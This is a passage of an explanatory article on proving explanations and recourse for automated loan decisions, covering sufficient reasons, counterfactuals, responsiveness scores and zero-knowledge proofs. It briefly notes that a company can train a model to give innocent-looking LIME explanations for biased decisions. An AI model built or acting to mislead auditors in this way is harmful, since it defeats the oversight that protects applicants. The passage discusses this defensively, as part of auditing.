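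The task is probably easier for lenders in one respect than these image results suggest, because the credit models and datasets described earlier have about twenty features, so the deletion algorithm would need about twenty queries instead of 784. But each query would have to cover the full range of incomes and debts, and the experiments on large networks did not attempt anything comparable.

### Allowing exceptions

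The definition of a sufficient reason allows no exceptions, so one odd combination of values can force an extra feature into it. The probabilistic version allows some. A set S now qualifies if

Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S ) ≥ δ

where z is a person drawn at random from some population and δ is a threshold such as 0.95. Setting δ to 1 brings back the original guarantee, apart from people who never occur in the population.

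In the loan example, suppose again that fair coin flips set the free features, and let δ be 0.6. Among people with a late payment, the rule refuses 5/8, or 62.5%. The late payment alone is therefore a valid probabilistic reason for the first applicant's refusal, although removing it would not have helped her. The bank accepts the other 37.5%, so she could meet someone who has the same "reason" but got a loan, as Clive did. A threshold of 0.95 would exclude this reason, but for any threshold below 1 the result depends on the chosen population, as it does with SHAP.

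The deletion algorithm can also return more features than necessary, because fixing more of the applicant's features can now weaken the guarantee. For example, among people with a late payment and a small loan, the chance of refusal drops to 25%. When the algorithm frees H with the other three features fixed, the chance of refusal is 50%, below the threshold, so it keeps H. It keeps U for the same reason, then frees D and L and returns {H, U}, even though H alone would have met the threshold, at 62.5%. A second pass would correct this case, but in other models no single feature can be removed even though several could be removed together.

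Bassan, Huang and Katz report that finding a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, although the exact version of the problem is easy for them. They prove that the probabilistic version becomes easy for any model if the explanation describes the model's behaviour averaged over a fixed dataset. An auditor might want such an explanation, but it would not explain an individual refusal. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) instead relaxes the definition so that reasons for a tree's individual decisions are quick to compute, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that the guarantees about the quality of these reasons are weak.

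### Objections and replies

A decision can have several sufficient reasons, as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes, and the explainer may be able to choose among them. For the second loan applicant, the deletion algorithm returns {D, L} if it tests H and U first, and {H, U} if it tests D and L first. The bank could choose the order that produces the reason it prefers. If it reported only {D, L}, she might prove that the late payment was a mistake and still be refused because of {H, U}.

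The bank has less freedom than with attributions, since every reason it can choose is true of the model. It could not blame the first applicant's refusal on the late payment, whatever order it used. Ignatiev and colleagues also use the relation between the two kinds of reason to list all of them, which would remove the choice. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that finding the contrastive reasons first is often the faster way to find a shortest sufficient reason, although the last step is NP-hard. A full list may be too long to send to anyone, but the bank could at least tell the second applicant that another sufficient reason exists, so she would know that disproving the late payment is not enough.

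Another objection is that the proof covers people who cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The explanation is still true, but it may include features needed only to exclude impossible cases. Suppose every applicant with a short credit history also had heavy card use, because banks give new customers low limits. Then {H} alone would guarantee refusal among real applicants, and U would be unnecessary. The contrastive reason {U} would also be misleading, since nobody could have a short history and light card use.

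Marques-Silva and Ignatiev concede this point and cite work by Gorji and Rubin that adds constraints on which records are possible. But those constraints have to be right. If one new customer with light card use applies and the bank accepts him, the claim that a short history guarantees refusal is false. An applicant should therefore be able to see any constraints the proof relies on.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also admit that reasons can be too long to use. An explanation made of 200 pixels may form a recognisable shape, but a person can't practically contest a list of 200 facts. Probabilistic reasons are shorter but have the losses described above.

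The basic definition also fixes each feature at an exact value. If the model used the actual percentage of card use, the reason might include the applicant's use of 91%, and she could not tell whether 85% would also have led to refusal. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces the exact value with a set of values for which the guarantee still holds, such as "above 80%". This is more useful for contesting a decision because, if her true figure is 85%, she knows that correcting the entry will not reverse the refusal, provided that the other values in the reason are right.

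### Models simple enough to read

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly, instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. The model itself would then be the explanation. For a decision tree, the explanation would be the path of tests the applicant went through.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that such paths are often longer than necessary. Suppose the bank writes the loan rule as a tree that tests D, L, H and U in that order. The first applicant's path is "late payment, small loan, short history, heavy card use", so the explanation again includes the late payment. Testing H first would fix her path, but it would add the length of credit history to the path of an applicant refused only for a late payment and a large loan. Any feature the tree tests first will be irrelevant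 for some refused applicant.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that, for some functions, every decision tree has paths with arbitrarily many unnecessary features. They also found redundancy throughout their experiments, including in published trees. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite earlier tests in which often more than 80% of a tree's paths were longer than necessary. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) concludes that calling decision trees interpretable is a misconception.

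That goes too far as a reply to Rudin. A path through a decision tree always guarantees the decision, so a redundant path is still a true explanation, and the deletion algorithm can shorten it quickly. A proof is therefore quick to compute for a tree. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev are right that a long path can mislead someone about which facts to dispute, but they know how to shorten the path, and this is a reason to do so before sending it.

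The proof is unnecessary for some models. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) considers models written as sets of if-then rules. If rules with different outcomes never apply to the same person, and no rule contains a redundant condition, the rule that applied to the applicant is a sufficient reason. The loan rule meets these requirements when written as "refuse if H and U; refuse if D and L; otherwise accept", provided "otherwise" means neither refusal rule applies. The first applicant can read {H, U} directly from the first refusal rule, without a solver. When a model doesn't meet these requirements, finding a sufficient reason can be computationally hard, even if the model looks readable, as an ordered list of rules does.

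Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call formal explanations the only viable option in high-risk settings. Reading a short set of rules that meets these conditions provides the same guarantee, and the applicant can also test a corrected record herself. A lender loses little under the proposal if a readable model predicts about as well as a complicated one, which the lender can test on its own data. If the lender chooses a large neural network anyway, the work of proving its explanations results from that choice.

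## Guarantees about what would change the decision

A contrastive reason may name a feature the applicant cannot change. The first loan applicant can pay down her card this month, but she can't make her credit history two years long. Recourse is a change she can make that would turn the decision in her favour.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which explain a decision by describing a similar case with a different outcome. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refused her because she earned £30,000 and would have accepted her at £45,000. The lender can give this explanation without disclosing how its model works.

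To find one, a program starts from the person's record x and looks for a record x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model's score, y′ is the score she needs and d is the distance between the two records. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The suggested distance adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each by how widely that feature varies in the data. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

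Anyone with access to the model can check that x′ changes the decision by running the model once. Proving that x′ is the nearest such record is harder, because the search can stop at a record that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result, which reduces this risk but does not prove that no nearer record exists.

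The nearest record may also differ from the person's own in ways they cannot change. In one test, a neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test score and race. For one black student, the nearest record with an average predicted grade had a test score of 33.5 instead of 28 and a different race. This is good evidence that the prediction depends on race, but the student cannot use it as advice. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one way to change the outcome.

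### What the applicant can change

A program can exclude impossible advice if someone writes down the limits on each feature. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, describe several kinds of constraint:

- Some features cannot change at all, or not through anything the person does.
- Some can move in only one direction. A person who has applied before cannot become a first-time applicant.
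- Some are linked by definition. Someone who stops working also has zero working hours per week.
- Some are linked by time. Two more years of account history make the person two years older.

An action is a change to the record that respects all the constraints. If A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with record x, her reachable set is

R(x) = { x + a : a ∈ A(x) }

Suppose the loan applicant wants an answer this month. She can't change her short history or her late payment in that time, but she can pay down her card and choose how much to borrow. Her reachable set has four records, including her current one.

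| Card use | Loan | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 10,000 euros or less | Refuse (present record) |
| 80% or below | 10,000 euros or less | Accept |
| Above 80% | Above 10,000 euros | Refuse |
| 80% or below | Above 10,000 euros | Refuse |

### Certifying that no feasible change would help

The method of Kothari and colleagues checks whether a person can take any action that would change the decision. It returns an action that works, a proof that none exists, or no answer if it cannot determine which is the case.

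To prove that no permitted action would reverse a refusal, a solver finds the smallest permitted action, adds the resulting record to a list, rules that action out and searches again. When no actions remain, the list contains every reachable record. The program then runs the model on each one. If the model refuses them all, the proof is complete. The solver handles only the constraints, so nobody has to translate the model into logic, and the same list works for any model. The list can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the program reduces the work by handling unconnected groups of features separately.

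The second loan applicant asks for 15,000 euros and fails both parts of the rule. If she needs the whole sum this month, she can change only her card use. The model rejects both of her reachable records, so she then has no recourse. If 10,000 euros were enough, she could get the loan by borrowing less and paying down her card.

The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the constraints. Kothari and colleagues recommend using only indisputable ones, such as the fact that people do not get younger. A "no" answer is then secure, because further limits on what the person can do would only shrink the reachable set. A "yes" is less secure, because she may face limits the lender does not know about, such as having no money to pay down the card.

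Many programs that generate counterfactuals handle only simple constraints. Kothari and colleagues tested one, DiCE, on applications for home-equity loans published by the credit-scoring company FICO. For a model built with XGBoost, a popular method for combining decision trees, DiCE gave 42.1% of the refused applicants advice they could not possibly follow. For another 21.1%, it found no recourse, although some existed.

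Listing every record is possible only when features take a limited number of values, and an audit of past applicants can miss future ones who have no recourse. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, address both problems for linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Their program searches for a range of feature values within which nobody has recourse, along with an algebraic proof that nobody in that range can satisfy the constraints and be accepted. If it proves that no such range exists, every possible applicant in the region under audit has recourse. An auditor needs the model and a description of the people it will be used on, but no personal data.

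### Responsiveness scores

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measure how often changing a single feature would work. The score of feature j is

μⱼ(x) = (1 / |Rⱼ(x)|) · Σ 1[f(x′) = accept]

where Rⱼ(x) contains the records the person can reach by changing feature j, along with any effects of that change on other features. The sum runs over these records and counts the acceptances.

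In one example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would accept her with two loans or with none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, so it scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she cannot change it.

For the first loan applicant, card use scores 1 this month and every other feature scores 0. For the second, all four features score 0 even if she is free to borrow less, because she has to change two of them together. Scores of 0 on every feature therefore do not prove that a person has no recourse.

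A score is not the person's chance of success, because it gives equal weight to easy and difficult changes and depends on the limits set for each feature. In one of the datasets Cheon, Friedler and Ustun used, monthly income could take any value up to 3,008,750. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) warns that loose limits allow unrealistic changes, while tight ones can lead to the premature conclusion that recourse is impossible.

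If a program lists every reachable record, the score is exact, and a zero proves that no change to that feature alone would work. For features such as income, the program usually has to test a random sample, which supports only a statistical claim. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, calculate how large the sample must be. Suppose an auditor wants to claim that less than a fraction τ of the feasible changes would succeed, with a probability of at most α of claiming this wrongly. She needs at least

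n > log α / log(1 − τ)

samples. If both α and τ are 1%, she needs 459, and every one must fail. But if one feasible change in a thousand works, a sample of 459 will miss all of them about 63% of the time. The result shows that successful changes are rare, which is less than a certificate that there are none.

The same paper suggests that when people disagree about the constraints, the auditor can repeat the test under each version. If the person has almost no successful changes under any of them, the disagreement does not affect the conclusion.

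### Testing the reasons that lenders give

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun used their scores to examine the kind of notice a lender might send. They trained logistic regression (a linear model), random forest and XGBoost models on each of three public datasets: the FICO data (5,842 people), the German loan applicants (1,000) and Give Me Some Credit (120,268). For every refused person, they built notices naming up to four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, following the CFPB's recommended number of reasons. They divided numerical features into ranges so they could list every reachable record.

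The table gives percentages of the people refused. The last two columns show how often a notice named no feature that would reverse the decision if the person changed it alone.

| Data and model | No recourse | One change is enough | Several changes needed | SHAP notice names none that work | LIME notice names none that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 36.8 | 77.3 | 92.7 |
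| FICO, XGBoost | 53.1 | 25.3 | 21.6 | 82.3 | 93.2 |
| FICO, random forest | 31.3 | 31.7 | 37.0 | 78.2 | 86.5 |
| German, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| German, XGBoost | 11.8 | 68.2 | 20.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| German, random forest | 28.6 | 48.0 | 23.4 | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 12.0 | 46.8 | 65.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5 | 76.0 | 12.5 | 43.3 | 41.8 |
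| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2 | 93.2 | 6.6 | 26.8 | 56.5 |

The last two columns make SHAP and LIME look worse than they are. With logistic regression on the FICO data, no change to a single feature would have reversed the decision for 59% of refused applicants, so no notice could have named one. Among the other 41%, SHAP named a feature that would have worked for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. With XGBoost, the figures are 70% and 27%. SHAP's result on the German data is harder to excuse. With logistic regression, changing a single feature was enough for 74.2% of refused applicants, but SHAP did not name a working feature for any of them.

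Leaving out features that nobody can change helped only a little. For logistic regression on the FICO data, 70.3% of the SHAP notices still named no feature that would change the decision if changed alone. Notices based on responsiveness scores name only features that would, because of how the scores are defined. As a result, only the 41% of people who could change the decision through a single feature receive a list. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun suggest withholding explanations from people with no recourse and alerting developers or regulators instead. That seems unwise where people have a right to contest, because those with no recourse may have the most reason to dispute the rule.

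The share of people without recourse also depends on the particular model. Using the same FICO data, Kothari and colleagues report 22.3% for XGBoost, compared with 53.1% here. The two papers agree exactly on logistic regression and random forests, so the XGBoost models themselves probably differed. A lender that wanted to leave fewer people without recourse would choose XGBoost over a random forest based on the earlier figures, but the random forest based on the later ones, so it needs to test the model it will use.

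A notice can mislead even when it names a feature that could change the decision, if it does not give the direction and size of the change needed. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun trained another XGBoost model on Give Me Some Credit, this time with exact numerical values, and tested 500 sampled changes for each feature a person could alter. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would accept her below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, so she would be approved at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only change in income that would get her the loan was a drop of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME notices named even one feature that would lead to approval whenever it changed by more than some threshold in the direction most people would expect.

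### What the guarantee holds fixed

A guarantee of recourse covers one complete record, x′. Suppose the bank tells the first loan applicant that the model will accept her if she reduces her card use to 80% or below. She does so, but then asks for 15,000 euros. The bank refuses her because her record now combines a late payment with a request for a large loan. The guarantee was correct, but it applied only if the loan stayed small.

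The bank could avoid this by computing a sufficient reason for the acceptance at x′, which here is card use of 80% or below together with a loan of 10,000 euros or less. These two conditions guarantee acceptance whatever her history and late payments are, so she would know what she must keep the same and that another late payment in the meantime would not matter. For the applicant using 99% of her credit, the bank would also need to state a range of values, since the model might refuse her if she reduced her card use too far.

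Certificates also depend on assumptions about how difficult each change is. *CERBO* (2026) provides individual certificates of manageable recourse for models like XGBoost, and guarantees the rate at which such recourse exists across a population. But it warns that a certified change may be too difficult or undesirable if those assumptions are wrong. Under one set of assumptions, many of the changes found for the Adult dataset involved working fewer hours. The population guarantee does not ensure recourse for every person or an equal rate for every group. A change may also reverse the model's decision without making the person more likely to repay a loan.

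### When the lender updates the model

Paying down a card can take months, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. Some methods therefore look for an x′ that a future model f′ is also likely to accept:

Pr( f′(x′) = accept ) ≥ p

The probability is over a set of possible future models, and the guarantee covers only that set. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026), for instance, proves a bound for a model change of a given size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes other methods that account for the randomness in retraining a random forest or for any change to a model's parameters within fixed limits.

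Retraining can change a model far more than such limits allow. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested six of these methods on neural networks, using four datasets and eight kinds of model change. Small random changes to the parameters altered 0.95% of the networks' decisions on average, while retraining on a resampled version of the data altered 4.9%. One method has a probabilistic certificate for small parameter changes. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining from a different random starting point, which the certificate does not cover. On the FICO data, about 95% of the method's counterfactuals stayed valid across all eight kinds of change.

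The most durable method, RobX, kept at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals valid in every test, but they required people to change more. On the FICO data, RobX's stricter setting raised the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without making the counterfactuals more durable.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object that this places the whole burden on the applicant. They show that durable advice steers people towards feature values that mostly have favourable outcomes in the training data, and that these values usually reflect the majority group. In most of the 36 datasets in their main experiment, more durable advice was associated with larger gaps between groups in the burden of obtaining a favourable decision.

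They propose that the lender should share the work. It would train k models that predict about equally well and deploy one that honours its earlier advice. If a randomly chosen model accepts x′ with probability p, and the lender draws its models independently, the chance that at least one of them accepts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.3 and k = 10, this is 97%. The formula applies to one person, but the lender has to use the same model for everyone. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 or 100 models increased the share of advice that remained valid, but some people's advice still became invalid.

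Wachter and colleagues had suggested a simpler solution in 2017. The lender could keep using the old model for that applicant, or agree by contract to accept her if she meets the stated terms within a set period. A contract puts the risk of a model update on the lender, which decides when to update. The applicant can also tell whether the lender has broken the contract without seeing any model, because she only needs to know whether she met the terms and was refused.

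One objection to using recourse as a remedy is that such a promise concerns her next application, whereas contesting concerns a decision already made. Wachter and colleagues themselves treat recourse and contesting as separate aims. An applicant who pays down her card to qualify for a loan has not challenged the original refusal.

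## Cryptographic proof that an explanation was computed as stated

An applicant who receives a proved reason or a certificate of recourse still has to trust that it describes the model that refused her. The lender could show her the model, but it may want to hide it from competitors and from applicants who would adjust their records to get approved. In 2017, Kroll and colleagues proposed using two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, to let an authority show that it fixed one rule in advance and applied it to everyone, without disclosing the rule.

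### Commitments

Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a sealed envelope. The authority applies a public formula to a file, such as its decision rule, and a secret random number called the opening key. It then publishes the result, a short string of characters. If it later reveals the file and the key, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the published string.

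A commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can work out the file from the string. It is also binding, meaning the authority cannot find a different file and key that produce the same string.

Suppose everyone in the loan example knows the form of the bank's rule but not its content. The bank has a secret list of items, each a single feature or a pair of features, and it refuses anyone who has every feature in at least one item. For the published rule, the list is HU and DL. For the harsher rule, which refuses anyone with a late payment, it is HU and D. Ten items are possible, so there are 1,024 possible lists. If the formula didn't use the random key, an applicant could put all 1,024 lists through it and find the one that gives the published string.

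Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments somewhere that establishes a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. If the date is well before the first decision, the authority can't have tailored the rule to particular people.

A commitment does not prove that the authority used the rule it committed to. The authority could also commit to a meaningless file or destroy the key, and nobody would know until a court ordered it to disclose the file. The court could then presume that the missing file was unfavorable to the authority, but evidence at the time of the decision would be better.

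### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof provides that evidence. It convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true, and it has three properties:

- It is complete. If the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the checker always accepts.
- It is sound. If the statement is false, the checker will almost certainly reject it, however the other side cheats.
- It is zero-knowledge. The checker learns only that the statement is true.

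To produce such a proof, software first turns the calculation into equations built from additions and multiplications. In the loan example, let e(HU) be 1 if the pair HU is on the bank's list and 0 if it is not, and likewise for the other items. The applicant has H, U and D but not L, so six items could apply to her. At least one of them is on the list exactly when

(1 − e(H)) · (1 − e(U)) · (1 − e(D)) · (1 − e(HU)) · (1 − e(HD)) · (1 − e(UD)) = 0

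The bank proves that the list inside its commitment satisfies this equation. The applicant learns that the committed list requires the bank to refuse her, but not which item caused the refusal. If none of the six items were on the list, the product would be 1 and the bank could not produce a valid proof.

The software encodes the secret values so that a false equation would fail almost any randomly chosen test. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) explains that in early versions, the checker sent the tests over several rounds. Current systems usually generate the tests with a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can control, so the bank can send a single file.

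Kroll and colleagues apply this to any automated decision, using commitments to the rule, the person's data and the outcome. A zero-knowledge proof shows that applying the rule to the data gives the outcome. Since every proof refers to the same commitment to the rule, people can check that the authority used the same rule for all of them. If someone sues, a court can order the authority to open the commitments and check their contents against what the authority published.

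The applicant now has evidence of which model refused her, but no explanation.

### Proving a LIME explanation

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, extend the idea to explanations. Their system proves that a lender computed a LIME explanation correctly, using the same model that made the decision. It works as follows:

1. Before any applications arrive, the bank commits to the numbers inside its model and to a secret random number. The model's general layout is public.
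2. The applicant submits her record with a random number of her own.
3. The bank adds the two random numbers. A hash function turns the sum into the artificial records that LIME needs.
4. The bank runs the model on the applicant's record and on every artificial record, fits LIME's weighted sum and keeps the largest coefficients.
5. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it carried out all these steps with the committed model.
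6. The applicant checks the proof with a program that does not need the model.

The two random numbers stop the bank from drawing many sets of artificial records and choosing the set that gives the most convenient explanation. The bank fixed its number before it saw hers, and she does not know the bank's, so neither can control the result. Kroll and colleagues had suggested a similar method for lotteries, in which the applicant enters a short random number on the application form.

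Because the bank sees the explanation before the applicant does, it could still claim a technical fault and ask her for another number whenever it disliked the result. Lenders would need a rule that the applicant's original number stands.

### Why checking costs less than recomputing

LIME finds its coefficients by searching for the weighted sum with the smallest total error. Proving every step of that search would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues prove only that the answer is close to the best possible one.

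Let X be the table of n artificial records and y the model's outputs, both scaled by LIME's distance weights. Let w be the coefficients and α the strength of the penalty for large coefficients. LIME minimises

P(w) = (1/2n) · ‖Xw − y‖² + α · ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. There is a companion formula for a second set of numbers, v:

D(v) = −(n/2) · ‖v‖² − vᵀy

If every entry of Xᵀv lies between −α and α, then D(v) cannot exceed the minimum of P. The bank supplies both w and v. If P(w) − D(v) is at most ε, then P(w) is within ε of that minimum, and the checker only needs to evaluate two formulas.

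Suppose the bank submits w = 0.4 and v = −0.5 for a single artificial record with X = 1, y = 1 and α = 0.5. Then P(w) = 0.38 and D(v) = 0.375, so no coefficient could have lowered the total by more than the difference, 0.005.

The guarantee covers the total error, but the coefficients can vary more. In this example, any coefficient from 0.4 to 0.6 passes with a tolerance of ε = 0.005. The tolerance has to be small, or the bank could choose among several explanations that all pass. It can't be zero, because the software works with whole numbers and has to round the answer.

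### What the proofs cost

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets, two of them about credit, with 14 to 23 features each. They used small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and small random forests of five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 artificial records and named five features. The computer had 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, but the researchers did not explicitly spread the work across them.

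For the neural networks, proving a standard LIME explanation took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking the proof took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most 13 KB. These maxima cover four variants of LIME, which draw and weight the artificial records differently. The table gives averages and includes the random forests, which took longer.

| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
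|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

BorderLIME is meant for applicants far from the border between acceptance and refusal. If the model refuses every artificial record near the applicant, LIME has no differences to explain. BorderLIME first looks for a nearby record with the opposite outcome and explains the model's behaviour there. For neural networks, its explanations matched the model at least as well as LIME's.

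The proving times above are short enough for a loan decision, but they are for only 300 artificial records. The proof must cover the model's output on every artificial record, so the lender has a reason to use few of them. When the researchers raised the number from 300 to 5,000, the explanations matched the model better.

Rounding the networks' internal numbers to four decimal places also lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point. The bank has to make its decisions with the rounded model, because otherwise the proof would describe a model the bank doesn't use.

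### Larger models

Other researchers have proved that single runs of far larger models were computed correctly, a task called verified inference. In November 2025, *DiFR* described zero-knowledge proofs as impractical for language models in production. It cited a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

A year later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a language model and then prove that a response came from it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters and keeps them secret. On one GPU, it covers about 111 tokens (words or parts of words) per second when it proves 24 requests together. Each proof is about 18.8 MB and by default checks only one token of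 the answer. According to *Maverick* (2026), a single proof for a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds to produce and about 21 seconds to check.

A lender could describe each applicant to such a model in 1,024 tokens and ask for a one-word decision. At FlashProve's speed, proving the model's answers for LIME's 300 artificial records would take about 45 minutes, which is slow for a routine refusal but feasible for a disputed one.

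Solberg's own system proves a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. It does not keep the model secret, so it suits models that anyone can download. Ordinary language models use floating-point arithmetic, where the result can depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers, so the same input can give different outputs. To avoid this, Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. On a standard set of texts, the two versions ranked the same next token first 86.3% of the time, so a proof about the integer version does not establish what the original model would have produced.

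A language model can also write explanations. Verified inference could prove that a particular model wrote the sentence "we refused you because of a late payment", but not that the sentence is true.

### What remains unproved

Yadav and colleagues' method lets the bank prove that it ran LIME correctly, but the explanation keeps all of LIME's weaknesses. In the loan example, LIME with a very wide kernel gives the late payment the same coefficient as the short history. The bank can prove that it calculated these coefficients correctly, and the applicant may still spend months disputing a late payment that had no effect.

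A bank could also commit to a model built to mislead LIME, and every proof would still be valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company can train a model to give innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions. They suggest adding a proof of how the company trained it. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such proofs for XGBoost models, showing that the model came from a stated training procedure and a committed dataset. The proofs would expose a departure from the procedure, but the dataset could still be biased.

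The applicant's data may be wrong too. In the system of Yadav and colleagues, she needs her full record to check the proof, so she at least sees what the bank entered. Kroll and colleagues allow the data to stay hidden behind a commitment, so she could hold a valid proof about a record she has never seen. In both systems, a proof based on card use of 91% is valid even if the true figure is 60%.

The committed rule may also be unlawful, although an authority can prove that the rule meets any requirement that can be written as an equation. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, the software evaluates each applicant twice, once with the recorded gender and once with the other, and the authority proves that the outcomes are the same.

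Other proofs concern fairness across a population. *FairZK* (2025) proves a bound on the unfairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It calculates the bound from the model's parameters and aggregate information about the people the model will assess, without testing the model on a particular dataset. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an auditor does use test data, a result proved on data the company already knew may not hold for new applicants. The test data must therefore be fresh and independent of the model. A fairness proof could support or weaken a claim of discrimination, but it would not show why the bank refused a particular applicant.

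### Who would keep the commitments and choose the method

A commitment protects applicants only if they can all see the same one. If a bank sent each applicant a separate commitment with her letter, it could use a different model for each person and still give everyone a valid proof. Someone therefore has to keep a public, dated record of commitments. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a similar system for court-supervised surveillance, in which judges, law enforcement and companies publish commitments to their actions and prove that their behaviour is consistent. A financial regulator could keep such a register for lenders. Luck and colleagues write that an auditor who has approved a model can sign its commitment, so customers can confirm that the company still uses that version.

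The register would need a new entry whenever the lender retrained its model. Kroll and colleagues report that many US jurisdictions have replaced certified voting software with updated versions that nobody had certified. A proof tied to the registered commitment would reveal a similar replacement of the lender's model. But some models update themselves after every decision, and a lender using one would have to either freeze it for a period or register a commitment for every version.

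Someone must also choose the explanation method and its settings. Yadav and colleagues let the bank publish its LIME settings or commit to them in secret. Either option prevents the bank from changing them between applicants, but the bank can still try many settings beforehand and choose those whose explanations are hardest to dispute. If the settings are secret, the applicant also cannot interpret the coefficients, because their meaning depends on the kernel width.

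A regulator could prescribe one method and publish the settings. This would remove most of the bank's discretion, though not its choice among equally accurate models. The regulator would then have to justify choosing LIME over SHAP, or one kernel width over another, and cryptography provides no grounds for that decision. A sufficient reason is easier to prescribe because its definition has no such settings.

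### Proving a sufficient reason instead

The bank in the loan example could prove that HU is on its committed list and that neither H nor U is on it alone. The applicant would then know that {H, U} is a sufficient reason for her refusal under the rule the bank actually applied. If the bank also proved that D, HD and UD are not on the list, she would know that disproving the late payment could not help her.

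This would also have exposed the switch to the harsher rule. Suppose the bank has committed to that rule but tells the applicant that paying down her card will get her the loan. With U changed to 0, the items that could apply to her are H, D and HD. The bank has to prove that none of them is on its list, but D is, so no valid proof exists.

Kroll and colleagues note that zero-knowledge techniques work for any program, including one that analyses the decision rule. A bank could therefore prove sufficient reasons for real models in principle, though the amount of computation would depend on the model. For a monotone model, where each feature can push the decision in only one direction, the proof might take less computation than one for LIME. For a sufficient reason with four features, the bank needs one model run to prove that they guarantee the refusal and one more for each feature to prove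 that it is needed. That makes five runs instead of LIME's 300, plus a single proof that the committed model is monotone. For a large neural network, the bank would have to prove the result of a solver's search, which can take hours even without cryptography.

Proving claims about recourse would also take little computation in many cases. Proving that a particular changed record would succeed takes a single run of the model, and proving that no feasible change would help takes one run for each reachable record.

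These proofs would give the applicant both faithfulness and identity, but they would weaken the lender's secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement it proves, and here the statement is part of the rule. If one refused applicant received the reason {H, U} and another received {D, L}, they could compare letters and learn both of the bank's grounds for refusal. A lender with hundreds of features would reveal much less of its rule in each letter. Still, a lender that wants to keep its model secret has a reason to prefer proving attributions, which reveal less about the rule and are less useful to the person contesting the decision.

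## Classifiers that must show their evidence to a verifier

The methods described so far take a finished model and prove something about it. A lender could instead build its decision system from two programs, one that selects some of the applicant's features and one that decides from those features alone. The selected features then serve as the explanation. The deciding program receives no other information from the applicant's record. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls this property certification of exclusion.

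This guarantee is weaker than it looks. The selecting program sees the whole record, so its choice of features can itself carry information.

### How two cooperating programs can cheat

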